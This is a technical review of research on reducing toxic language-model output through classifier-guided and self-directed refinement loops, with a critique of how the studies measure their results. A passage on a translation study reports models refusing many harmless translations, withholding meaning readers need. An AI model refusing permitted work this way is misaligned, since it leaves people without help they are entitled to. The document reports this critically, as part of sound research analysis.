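Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, divided the work between two models. A generator writes the first continuation of a prompt, and a separate corrector rewrites it. Their method, Self-Correct, leaves the generator unchanged and needs no human-written corrections. The corrector learns from pairs of machine-written texts that Perspective API has ranked:

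1. Sample. The generator writes several continuations of each training prompt. Perspective API scores them, and they all go into a pool.
2. Pair. Within each prompt, every continuation y forms a pair with every less toxic continuation y′.
3. Choose. The training procedure draws pairs at random, favouring those with a large improvement and those whose two texts are similar.
4. Train. The corrector learns to write y′ when it receives the prompt and y.
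5. Explore. The corrector rewrites texts from the pool. The API scores the rewrites, which join the pool, and the procedure returns to step 2.

In step 3, the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to

exp(α × [v(y′) − v(y)] + β × s(y, y′))

Here v is a value that rises as toxicity falls, s is the similarity of the two texts, and α and β are their respective weights. Suppose a draft has a toxicity score of 0.80. One possible correction has a toxicity score of 0.10 and a similarity to the draft of 0.3, and another has a toxicity score of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.7. If α and β are both 5, the exponents are 5.0 and 6.0, so the procedure picks the closer text 2.7 times as often as the less toxic one. If β were zero, it would instead pick the less toxic text 2.7 times as often.

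Welleck and colleagues used GPT-2 Large for both roles. They trained the corrector on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and tested it on 10,000 non-toxic ones, with 25 continuations per prompt and up to three corrections. In the main version, the corrector receives no toxicity scores during the test.

They compared it with published results for six older methods:

- PPLM adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, in the direction that a small toxicity classifier rates as safer.
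- GeDi changes the probability of each possible next word, using a small model that can write in either a toxic or a non-toxic style.
- DExperts also changes these probabilities, by comparing a model trained on clean text with one trained on toxic text.
- DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic text.
- PPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm, which here rewards the model for low toxicity scores.
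- Quark sorts the model's outputs into groups by score and trains it to write like the best group.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 43.44 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 25.21 | 0.84 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.22 | 0.84 |
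| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.79 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| Self-Correct | 0.171 | 0.026 | 11.81 | 0.80 |

Toxicity probability is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic output in 25. The last column measures diversity as the share of two-word sequences that are not repeats. Self-Correct cut the toxicity probability from 52.0% to 2.6% with almost no loss of fluency and a small loss of diversity. A second version also gives the corrector the kind of toxicity to reduce, such as profanity. It reached 2.0% but has to call the API for every draft.

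It is less clear how much the corrector uses the draft. Welleck and colleagues also applied it to drafts from GPT-2 XL and two versions of GPT-3, whose toxicity ranged from 0.182 to 0.383. After correction, toxicity was between 0.023 and 0.027 for all three models. The corrector may therefore have learned to write clean continuations of its own, largely independent of the draft. Their published example is consistent with this. The prompt breaks off as a politician named Waters starts to criticize the Trump administration, and the draft continues with "bunch of idiots". In the corrected version, Waters calls the administration's support for a trade agreement "a total non-event", which is polite but shares almost nothing with the draft. Testing the corrector without a draft would have settled the question.

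The experiment also lacks a comparison with plain resampling. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) had tested such a method a year earlier on a different model. The method draws up to four continuations, stops if a classifier rates one as clean, and otherwise keeps the least toxic. On non-toxic prompts, this lowered the toxicity probability from 44% to 5% and the expected maximum toxicity from 0.47 to 0.25. Self-Correct also writes at most four texts per output. Its results are somewhat better, but the models differ, and resampling alone clearly achieves most of a reduction this large. The advantage of Self-Correct is that its main version needs no classifier after training.

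The figures for the older methods also deserve some caution. PPLM hardly improves on GPT-2 in the table above, but it cut the toxicity probability from 48% to 17% in the original RealToxicityPrompts results, which Welbl and colleagues reprint.

### Putting the score into words

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) showed that a classifier can guide a model without any training. Perspective API returns an overall toxicity score and scores for six attributes, such as insult and profanity. CRITIC inserts the highest-scoring attribute and its score into a fixed sentence, for example "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model receives this sentence with its draft and writes a new version. This repeats until the overall score falls below 10% or four rounds have passed.

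The experiment tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, on 1,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. Gou and colleagues also ran a version of CRITIC without the tool, in which the model estimates the toxicity of its own draft and everything else stays the same.

| Model and method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
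|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.344 | 0.210 | 13.97 | 0.80 |
| with CRITIC | 0.180 | 0.045 | 14.43 | 0.81 |
| with CRITIC, no tool | 0.353 | 0.227 | 15.16 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | 0.325 | 0.192 | 14.54 | 0.77 |
| with CRITIC | 0.173 | 0.040 | 15.66 | 0.78 |
| with CRITIC, no tool | 0.339 | 0.223 | 17.33 | 0.77 |

With the API, ChatGPT's toxicity probability fell by 79%. Fluency got slightly worse, but diversity did not. Without the API, both models did slightly worse than with no refinement. Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is vital for detoxification.

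The paper reports no significance tests, but its counts allow a rough check. For ChatGPT, 192 of the 1,000 prompts led to a toxic output before refinement and 223 after refinement without the tool. An unpaired test gives p = 0.09 for this increase and p = 0.36 for the change in text-davinci-003. Under McNemar's paired test, ChatGPT's increase would be significant if the outputs for at most 250 prompts switched between toxic and non-toxic, but the paper doesn't give this number. The data therefore show that refinement without the tool didn't help much, but not whether it did harm.

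The API in CRITIC also both provides feedback on the draft and determines when the loop stops, and the comparison does not separate these effects. The stopping rule alone can lower the score, because a loop that keeps writing until a text scores below 10% will discard most toxic texts even if the model ignores the feedback. CRITIC lacks a baseline that writes up to five fresh answers and stops at the same score. Gou and colleagues compared criticism with repeated sampling on factual questions, where criticism did better by 3 to 5 percentage points, but they did not make this comparison for toxicity.

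*N-CRITICS*, by Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), added three chatbots as critics alongside Perspective API and kept the four-round limit and 10% stopping point. In one example, the prompt ends with "automated voices that don't give a" and the model continues with "damn about our frustrations". The API reports 57% profanity, the chatbots add their own estimates, and the rewrite scores 3.5%. On 1,700 non-toxic prompts, the mean toxicity score of WizardLM-13B, an open model, fell from 0.213 to 0.068. Mousavi and colleagues found no further gain from using more than four critics.

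They also claim to outperform ChatGPT and the trained methods, but they mistakenly compare a mean with maxima. Their results table lists the mean score of 0.068 beside CRITIC's 0.173 and Self-Correct's 0.171, which are expected maxima over 25 outputs. A mean is almost always lower than a maximum, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

### One classifier as critic and judge

Evaluation is circular when the classifier that guides the rewriting also grades the result. This exaggerates progress. A toxicity score is the sum of a text's true toxicity and the classifier's error, so a loop that searches for a low score will find texts that are less toxic, but also texts whose toxicity the classifier underestimates.

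Suppose the loop keeps the lowest-scoring of several rewrites. Let σₜ be the standard deviation of true toxicity among these rewrites and σₑ that of the classifier's error. If both have bell-shaped distributions and are independent, the share of the drop that is real is on average

σₜ² / (σₜ² + σₑ²)

If the two standard deviations are equal, only half of the measured drop is real. The real share shrinks as the rewrites become more alike in true toxicity, so the drop is especially likely to be overstated in late rounds of refinement.

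A second classifier that was not used in the loop can detect this if it makes different mistakes. If its errors are unrelated to the first classifier's, it will on average show only the half of the drop that is real. But if the two classifiers' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, the second will show (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the drop.

Toxicity classifiers can share errors. *Why So Toxic?*, a 2022 study of chatbot replies, found that Perspective API and another classifier, ToxicBert, agreed on 96% of texts. Three of the researchers labelled a sample, and a majority of them judged only 53% of the texts flagged by Perspective API and 43% of those flagged by ToxicBert to be toxic. A third classifier, DSC, agreed with Perspective API on only 79% of texts. Of the texts DSC flagged, 78% were toxic by the same labels, but it missed almost three quarters of the toxic texts. A classifier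 whose errors differ from those of the one guiding refinement is a more useful check than one that nearly always agrees with it.

Welbl and colleagues avoided circular evaluation in their resampling method by choosing among continuations with one classifier and scoring them with another, Perspective API. At least three people also rated each text. Average human ratings broadly agreed with the automatic scores, which is good evidence that detoxification methods can really reduce toxicity.

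The original refinement experiments have no such check on toxicity. Welleck et al. collected human ratings only for fluency in a different task, while Gou et al. and Mousavi et al. scored toxicity with Perspective API alone. The reductions are so large that some of the improvement is probably real, but the published scores don't show how much.

### Marking the harmful words

A score shows a model how toxic its text is, but not which words make it toxic. In *AEGIS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that also marks those words. Unlike the earlier systems, which rewrite a model's own continuations, it rewrites offensive posts by people, so it has to keep as much of the original meaning as possible.

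AEGIS has a detector for each of its three languages: English, Chinese and Korean. The detector labels every token as harmless, mildly harmful or strongly harmful, and joins neighbouring harmful tokens into spans. It drops single-token spans and those with a confidence below 0.6. A small language model then receives the post, the marked spans and the group they target, and drafts a rewrite. The detector compares the draft with the original and checks two thresholds, one for toxicity and one for similarity in meaning. If either check fails, the model criticizes its draft and revises it, up to three times.

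Park and colleagues compared three versions of the system. They measured toxicity with both Perspective API and their own detector. They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which plays no part in the loop, rate the rewrites from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Version | Toxicity score | Gemini: toxicity removed | Gemini: meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marked spans | 0.84 | 4.37 | 1.87 |
| Marked spans | 0.35 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
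| Marked spans and further rewriting | 0.25 | 4.66 | 3.19 |

Marking the spans reduced the toxicity score by more than half, but Gemini rated the unguided rewrites as less toxic than the guided ones. The two measures would disagree in this way if the detector gives low scores to texts in which the marked words were changed, although other explanations are possible. The evidence that further rewriting helps is stronger, because both measures show the benefit. But the study doesn't compare further rewriting with generating more rewrites.

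The two measures also give conflicting results for other systems. On English posts, ParaDetox, an older rewriting model, and AEGIS with the smaller of its two Llama 3.2 models both have a toxicity score of 0.34, but Gemini rated toxicity removal at 1.53 for ParaDetox and 4.00 for that version of AEGIS. Gemini's ratings could be wrong, and Park and colleagues call for human ratings.

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, a follow-up by the first author of AEGIS, reports a study in which 31 people compared guided and unguided rewrites of 60 posts without knowing which was which. The study used a different model, ready-made spans instead of the detector's, and a single rewrite instead of a loop. For 39 posts, most raters who chose a side preferred the unguided rewrite. For 15 they preferred the guided one, and six had no clear winner. McNemar's formula gives p = 0.001 for this difference.

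Raters who chose an unguided rewrite most often said that the guided one had left too much harm, while those who chose a guided rewrite mostly said that the unguided one had changed too much. Guided rewrites did about as well as unguided ones on posts labelled as strongly harmful (14 to 13) but lost 1 to 26 on mild ones. Two OpenAI models judged the same 60 pairs and also preferred the unguided rewrites overall, but their choices did not show this difference between strong and mild posts. The human ratings therefore added information that neither the classifier nor the model judges supplied.

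Human readers can also notice when a rewrite makes a text polite by changing its meaning. In one example from Park and colleagues, AEGIS turns a Chinese post that calls disabled people a burden to society into one that calls them a part of society. The new sentence is harmless, but it expresses a different opinion from the original.

### Steering the prompt instead of rewriting the answer

TIDE, the method that Saglam and Kalogerias published in February 2026, uses a classifier's score without putting it into words. The model never reads any criticism. Instead, TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, until the continuation scores below 0.5:

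1. Convert the prompt into a matrix of embeddings X. Generate a continuation and obtain its toxicity score Φ(X).
2. Make N copies of X, each with a small random change μUᵢ, where Uᵢ is random noise and μ sets its size. Generate and score a continuation for each copy. N is 8 or 16, depending on the model.
3. Estimate the direction in which toxicity rises: g = (1/N) × Σ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ × Uᵢ.
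4. Move X a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
5. If X has moved too far from the original prompt, pull it back to a set limit.
6. Generate a new continuation. Stop if its score is below 0.5, and otherwise return to step 2, for at most ten rounds.

The formula in step 3 gives the most weight to the random changes that affected the score most. TIDE moves away from changes that raised toxicity and towards those that lowered it. The method requires no access to the classifier's inner workings. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the same words, so the prompt's text stays the same.

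On 1,199 difficult prompts, the share for which at least one of three continuations was toxic fell from 63.9% to 0.3% for GPT-2 Large and from 61.7% to 6.0% for Llama 3.1-8B. Part of this drop follows from the setup, because TIDE stops refining at the same threshold used to count an output as toxic.

TIDE also uses a lot of computation. GPT-2 needed 3.17 rounds on average, each with nine scored continuations, for a total of about 29. Saglam and Kalogerias did not compare TIDE with choosing the best of 29 ordinary samples. Repeated samples would be very similar at the low randomness setting of their main experiments, so the comparison would be fairer with higher randomness.

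Unlike the founding experiments, this study used a second classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias graded the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that TIDE had not used. They compared TIDE with RAD, the word-by-word steering method, at the setting where the two had the most similar perplexity. The table shows the highest score among each prompt's three continuations, averaged over prompts.

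| Model | Perspective API: TIDE | Perspective API: RAD | Detoxify: TIDE | Detoxify: RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

TIDE remains ahead on all four models, so circular evaluation does not fully explain its advantage. But its lead for GPT-2 shrinks from 25% to 6%, which suggests that much of that lead was specific to Perspective API. For Qwen, the lead grows. The study does not report toxicity rates according to Detoxify, although toxicity rate was the metric on which TIDE had its largest lead over RAD.

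### The floor problem

Toxicity can't fall below zero, so a model that rarely produces toxic text leaves little room to show an improvement. The tests by Saglam and Kalogerias illustrate this because their prompts range from very difficult to almost harmless. BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and AttaQ contains questions meant to provoke harmful answers. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of three continuations was toxic. RAD was run at a strength of 100.

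| Test and model | Prompts | Untouched model | RAD | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts (difficult), GPT-2 Large | 1,199 | 0.639 | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| AttaQ, Qwen3-4B | 1,402 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| BOLD, Llama 3.1-8B | 23,679 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BOLD, Qwen3-4B | 23,679 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For Llama on BOLD, the baseline of 0.003 corresponds to between 60 and 82 of the almost 24,000 prompts. The result of 0.000 is rounded and could correspond to up to 11. Even for the smallest possible fall, from 60 to 11, McNemar's test gives a p-value far below 0.001, so the drop is not due to chance.

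A smaller study could not have shown this. If 0.3% of prompts lead to toxic output, a sample of 200 contains none 55% of the time, so the unmodified model would often score 0.000 too. Even if no prompts change from clean to toxic, at least six must change from toxic to clean for an exact McNemar test to be significant (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03). At a rate of 0.3%, finding six toxic outputs takes 2,000 prompts on average. Even if TIDE left no toxic output among the 23,679 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.013% by the rule of three.

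The zero rates don't distinguish the methods either. RAD also reaches 0.000 on BOLD with Llama, even at a tenth of the strength in the table. On AttaQ, Qwen's 0.001 with RAD and 0.000 with TIDE differ by one or two prompts out of 1,402, and the exact p-value is at least 0.5. Qwen's toxicity rate on BOLD was already too low to measure, but TIDE still lowered the mean score from 0.024 to 0.021 because it takes one step before it first checks whether to stop. A reader would hardly notice the difference between two sets of texts this harmless.

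Classifier errors are a bigger problem when toxic output is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 continuations are truly toxic, and a classifier catches eight of them but wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest, or about 20 texts. The measured toxicity rate is 0.28%, but 20 of the 28 flagged texts are harmless. A method that removes every flagged text will lower the measured rate to zero but leave two toxic texts.

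Welbl and colleagues found this pattern. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most continuations with a Perspective API score above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further optimization against such a score can teach a model to avoid a subject rather than an insult. Their filtered models became worse at predicting text about minority groups, more so than other text.

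High overall agreement between a classifier and human raters does not rule this out. Dong and colleagues had two people check a safety classifier on a model's answers to harmful requests, and their labels matched the classifier's at least 95% of the time. Before one of the edits to the model, the classifier flagged 84 English answers as unsafe and the raters flagged 88. Afterwards, the classifier flagged seven and the raters three. At least four of the classifier's seven remaining flags were therefore wrong, even though agreement was 96%. The classifier slightly understated the improvement, but it would have been a poor guide to removing the last few unsafe answers.

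## Refinement with no outside feedback

A model can also rewrite its own text without a score, a tool or an outside critic. This saves calling a classifier for every draft and avoids circular evaluation, because the classifier only grades the final text. But the model has to find the faults itself. Experiments since 2023 suggest that models are better at writing a milder version of a text than at judging whether the text needs one.

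### Moral self-correction by instruction

The idea became known as moral self-correction after Anthropic researchers Ganguli, Askell and colleagues published *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). They studied dialogue models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for giving the kind of answer people prefer. The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

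Three experiments measured stereotyping and discrimination, not toxicity. One used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. For some questions the context doesn't settle the answer, so any choice other than "unknown" counts as biased. Larger models were more biased when given only the question, but an instruction to avoid bias also reduced their bias more. Ganguli and colleagues conclude that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters and typically improves with model size and further RLHF.

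These models received the instruction before they answered and did not revise a draft. The experiments therefore show how much a better first prompt can achieve, which is the baseline a refinement loop has to improve on.

The threshold of 22 billion parameters appears to be too high. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes it in its title, and one of the toxicity studies below found improvements in a model with 7 billion parameters.

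### Seven rounds with GPT-3.5

Krishna (2023), in *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models*, tested whether repeated self-refinement reduces toxicity. GPT-3.5 completed difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The first request already asked for non-toxic content, and each follow-up told the model to evaluate the toxicity of its sentence and write a less toxic one. Krishna stopped after seven rounds because a longer conversation would have exceeded the model's input limit.

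At a temperature of 0.1, a setting with little randomness, the mean toxicity score fell from 0.31 to 0.18 after one round. At 0.8 it fell from 0.27 to 0.17. Most of the decline came in the early rounds. In the first round, about 70% of the samples improved and about 10% got worse.

Krishna reports no significance test, but chance is very unlikely to explain this result. Even with only 100 prompts, a split of 70 improvements to 10 deteriorations would give a McNemar statistic of 60² / 80 = 45 and a p-value far below 0.001. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the model had to repeat the prompt in its answer and Perspective API scored the whole sentence, including the prompt.

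One prompt contained an insult in capital letters and a remark about sign language. GPT-3.5 completed it by praising sign language as a beautiful and inclusive form of communication. The sentence still scored above 0.8 for toxicity, and it remained above 0.7 after seven rounds of refinement. The model identified the insult as the problem but couldn't remove it, because it had to repeat the prompt.

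The prompts therefore set a floor. Let F be the mean score the sentences would have if every completion were perfectly harmless. The model can only influence the part above F, and the share of that part removed in the first round is

(0.31 − 0.18) / (0.31 − F)

If F is zero, the loop removed 42% of the toxicity that the model could influence. If F is 0.10, it removed 62%, and if F is 0.18, it removed 100%. Krishna does not report F, but scoring each prompt with a neutral ending would give an estimate.

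The score can also fall below the floor if the model leaves out the prompt's opening. Another prompt began by swearing at Denmark. After the follow-up request, GPT-3.5 wrote two versions, one with the opening and one without it, and the reported score dropped to 0.1. A sentence with that opening is unlikely to score so low, so the score is probably for the version without it. If this happened often, part of the measured reduction came from deleting the user's words rather than from writing a milder continuation.

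The share of samples that got worse grew in later rounds, though it always stayed below the share that improved. Krishna calls this "self-doubt". A simpler explanation is that mean toxicity had almost stopped falling, so increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Random differences between drafts are enough to produce both.

The experiment doesn't justify Krishna's further conclusion that language models are "nearly flawless" at evaluating toxicity. In every follow-up, Krishna asked for a less toxic sentence regardless of how the model would have rated the last one, so the model could comply without evaluating anything.

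### Ten rounds and a probe of the hidden states

*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* extends this experiment to ten rounds with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The toxicity of its answers levelled off after about six rounds on average. On multiple-choice tasks, performance usually settled after the first round.

The paper attributes this to a "latent concept" inside the model. It assumes that a conversation x can activate either a moral concept C₊ or an immoral one C₋, and that the probability of the next answer y is

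p(y | x) = p(y | C₊, x) × p(C₊ | x) + p(y | C₋, x) × p(C₋ | x)

Repeated instructions to be less toxic push p(C₊ | x) towards 1, so the immoral term disappears. The model's uncertainty then falls, its answers vary less, and the toxicity score settles. The loss of variety needs separate evidence because the equation alone doesn't imply it. There may be as many polite ways to finish a sentence as rude ones.

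To observe the concept, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. The method works as follows:

1. Train a one-layer classifier to separate toxic from harmless comments in a public dataset from Jigsaw. It was right 91% of the time.
2. Treat the classifier's weights as a direction in the space of hidden states, running between toxic and harmless.
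3. In each round of refinement, measure how closely the hidden states point in that direction, and average over all layers.

The toxicity readings settled after several rounds, as the theory predicts. The researchers then replaced the usual instructions with hostile ones, which asked first for toxic content and then for something much more toxic than the last sentence. Hostile instructions in every round led to higher measured toxicity than a plain prompt. In another run, only rounds 2, 5 and 8 were hostile. Measured toxicity rose sharply as soon as a hostile instruction arrived, even if all earlier instructions had been benign.

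The paper calls the concept "irreversible", meaning that it stays moral as long as the instructions do. But in the hostile rounds, a single request for abuse reversed it, even after earlier requests for politeness. Convergence therefore seems to depend on repeating the same instruction, and a user who can add a message to the conversation could disrupt it.

The evidence on certainty is weaker. The researchers estimated the model's uncertainty by how much its possible answers varied in meaning. Uncertainty fell from round to round, but it kept falling after the toxicity score had levelled off. They argue that moderate certainty is enough to stabilize the text.

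To connect the concept with uncertainty, the researchers picked two random rounds from each of 2,000 conversations and trained a classifier to predict from the change in the probe readings whether uncertainty had fallen. It was right in 83% of the test cases, which the paper treats as evidence of a causal link. But both quantities change steadily over the rounds, so one would predict the other even without a causal link. The 83% also means little unless we know how often uncertainty fell, because always guessing "fell" might do nearly as well.

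Repetition could also explain the convergence. By round six, the conversation contains several of the model's own answers, and the model may be copying them. A run in which the follow-up asks for another completion without mentioning toxicity would test this. If the answers converge just as quickly, the moral content of the instruction isn't causing the convergence.

### Milder text without better judgment

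If refinement works because the model criticizes its draft, the model should be able to recognize the better of two versions. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) used a self-distinguishing task to test whether a model can tell its better output from its worse one. The paper concludes that models are not morally sensitive. Its analysis of their hidden states suggested that they also don't use external feedback effectively. The paper therefore does not regard moral self-correction as an innate ability.

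This result is consistent with the idea of an activated concept. A request for less toxic text could shift the style of whatever the model writes next, as Ganguli and colleagues' instructions did, even if the model never assesses its previous draft. But the result undermines the description of the loop as criticism followed by correction. If the model can't tell which version is better, its criticism probably isn't what improves the text.

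Such a comparison can be hard, however, because a draft and its rewrite may both be nearly harmless. People might struggle to rank them too. Llama-3.1-8B caught every toxic sentence in the ToxiGen test described earlier, but the differences there were much clearer. Models may detect open abuse well and still miss small improvements.

Weak self-assessment may also explain why two experiments with similar OpenAI models had different results. In CRITIC, ChatGPT did not improve when it estimated the toxicity of its own drafts, whereas Krishna found a large improvement. The CRITIC loop stops once the estimated toxicity is low enough, so a model that wrongly rates its draft below that level never rewrites it. Krishna's loop required a rewrite every time. The experiments also used different prompts and measures, so this explanation is only plausible.

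In mathematics also, models that detect more of their errors do not necessarily correct more of them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) collected wrong answers to school maths problems and asked each model whether its solution was correct. In a separate test, the model had to check the solution and correct any errors. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its errors but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, recognized 10% and corrected 29%, so it evidently fixed many answers that it would have called correct.

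### Blocking translations instead of rewriting them

Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler decision in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*. They had three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.2-3B, translate French sentences into English, and wanted the models to refuse any that contained offensive language. From the sentences that all three models translated, the researchers kept 445 offensive ones and 482 harmless ones. Each model then reviewed the resulting 927 translations.

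With the best wording, GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.8% of the unsafe translations and kept 97.8% of the safe ones. Gemini blocked at most 36.3% of the unsafe ones but kept all the safe ones. Llama, with its most accurate wording, blocked 88.9% of the unsafe translations but also 75.1% of the safe ones. It was right in 55.6% of cases, barely better than the 52% it would have got by blocking nothing.

The model could only repeat its translation or replace it with an apology, so this is a form of refusal, and no text became milder. Refusing also withholds the meaning of an offensive sentence from readers who may need it, which a toxicity score doesn't measure. The published example of an unsafe translation was already milder than the original, with "mess with" in place of a French obscenity.

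The researchers tried seven wordings of the review request. They also ran a control in which the model screened only the French query and did not consider a translation. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Question and permitted answers | Review: unsafe blocked | Review: safe kept | Query only: unsafe blocked | Query only: safe kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe? Label it | 26.3% | 100.0% | 41.1% | 100.0% |
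| Unsafe? Label it | 28.9% | 100.0% | 42.6% | 100.0% |
| Safe or unsafe? Label it | 29.3% | 99.9% | 43.1% | 100.0% |
| Safe? Refuse or repeat | 72.8% | 96.3% | 59.0% | 99.6% |
| Unsafe? Refuse or repeat | 62.5% | 97.6% | 58.4% | 99.9% |
| Safe or unsafe? Refuse or repeat | 75.8% | 97.8% | 54.2% | 100.0% |
| Give probabilities for refusing and repeating | 87.0% | 68.6% | 75.3% | 82.9% |

The answers the model was allowed to give had the largest effect on how many unsafe translations it caught. It caught 29.3% of them when it had to label its translation as safe or unsafe, and blocked 75.8% when it answered the same question by refusing or repeating the translation. A developer who tested only the labels would wrongly conclude that the model can hardly recognize offensive text.

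Liu and colleagues report that screening the query blocked as much unsafe text as reviewing the translation, but kept only 82.9% of the safe text, compared with 97.8%. However, these two figures come from different prompt wordings. The screening prompt asked for probabilities, while the review prompt asked the model to choose between refusing and repeating. When both prompts offered that choice, screening kept all the safe text but blocked only 54.2% of the unsafe text. When both asked for probabilities, reviewing the translation blocked more of both the safe and the unsafe text.

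Giving GPT-4o-mini the translation therefore made it refuse more often under four of the wordings and flag less often under the three that asked for a label. A fairer comparison uses the most accurate wording for each condition. Reviewing then gives the right decision 87.2% of the time and screening 80.1% (unpaired test, p < 0.001). The translation seems to add useful information, but to affect accuracy much less than the choice of wording does.

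The same paper reports a 77% reduction in gender-biased responses. In that experiment, the model only had to label its answer "biased" or "unbiased" when reviewing it. It recognized 77% of the biased answers but did not rewrite any. With a different wording of the review request, it recognized 9.6%.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose every prompt leads to a toxic answer 30% of the time. A researcher collects 100 first answers, keeps the 30 toxic ones and asks the model to refine them. If the refinement has no effect and the model just answers again, nine of the 30 new answers will be toxic on average. The researcher would report that refinement removed 70% of the toxicity.

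This is regression to the mean, which occurs when a researcher selects cases for an extreme first result that was partly due to chance. The mistake becomes clear if the model also retries the 70 prompts that first got clean answers, because 21 of the new answers will be toxic. Together with the nine, that makes 30, as many as before.

Real prompts don't all carry the same risk. If the average risk is m and its variance across prompts is v, the toxic share among fresh answers to the selected prompts is

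m + v / m

If every prompt has the same risk, v is zero and the share is 30%, so a fresh draw removes 70% of the toxic answers. This is the most that regression could remove in this example. If half the prompts have a risk of 10% and the other half 50%, v is 0.04 and the share is 0.30 + 0.04 / 0.30 = 43%, so a fresh draw removes 57%. If some prompts always lead to toxic text and the others never do, a fresh draw removes nothing. The actual figure depends on how concentrated toxic answers are on certain prompts, which researchers can measure only by sampling each prompt several times.

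The user does receive a less toxic answer, but it is a mistake to credit the model's self-criticism, because someone who knows which answers are toxic could achieve the same reduction by giving the model those prompts again.

This problem does not affect Krishna's mean scores. The dataset's creators chose difficult prompts before GPT-3.5 answered any of them, and Krishna kept all the answers, so generating new answers to the same prompts would have left the average at 0.31. The same applies to *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. The problem does affect Krishna's individual examples, because a sample chosen for its high initial score is likely to score lower on a second attempt even without refinement.

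Sentence selection could explain some of the refusals after reflection in the translation study. Liu and colleagues kept only the offensive sentences that all three models had translated. A model that refuses such sentences only some of the time would refuse some of these on a second attempt, even without reflection. A plain second request for a translation would measure this effect, but the control doesn't because it adds an instruction about safety. Selection biases the results for harmless sentences in the opposite direction, since all three models had translated these too and the share translated could only fall.

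Li's study is an even clearer case because it tested correction only on wrong first answers. Li ran the models at temperature 0, so repeating the same question would mostly have produced the same answer. But rewording the request can change the outcome much as a random draw would. The right control is a new prompt that asks the model to solve the problem without showing it the old solution.

Repeated reflection gives results similar to those expected from repeated independent attempts. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors in one attempt. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.732³ = 61% of cases, and three rounds of reflection reached 68%. For Claude 3 Haiku, the same calculation gives 64%, and the observed figure was 61%. Independence is a crude assumption, but these figures suggest that reflection itself adds little beyond the extra attempts.

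Li's main claim is that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors. A DeepSeek model that solved 94% of the problems corrected five of its 30 errors, or 16.7%. An unpaired test comparing this rate with GPT-3.5's gives p = 0.24, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, regression to the mean could explain it. A strong model rarely fails by bad luck, so its errors are mostly on problems it would get wrong again.

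### Where a second look helps

Studies that keep every first answer, right or wrong, show more clearly where refinement helps. In a second experiment, Krishna ran the loop on factual multiple-choice questions. In the first round, about 45% of the answers changed from right to wrong and about 15% from wrong to right. The same kind of loop that made this model's output less toxic also made its answers less truthful.

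*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on logic, reasoning, expert knowledge and word games. Revision worked best on satisfiability problems, which ask for true or false values that make a long logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. One extra pass removed 66% of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On reasoning and expert questions, models changed up to 13.25% of their answers from right to wrong.

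The researchers also had two language models rate 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easy the answers are to check. Accuracy rose more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). It rose by 16 percentage points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, but fell by 4 points on film recommendations and by 3 on a task about sarcasm.

The gain on satisfiability may not all come from revision. Both prompts called for a valid solution, but only the second included an instruction to check the formula clause by clause. A single answer generated with that instruction would have been a fairer baseline.

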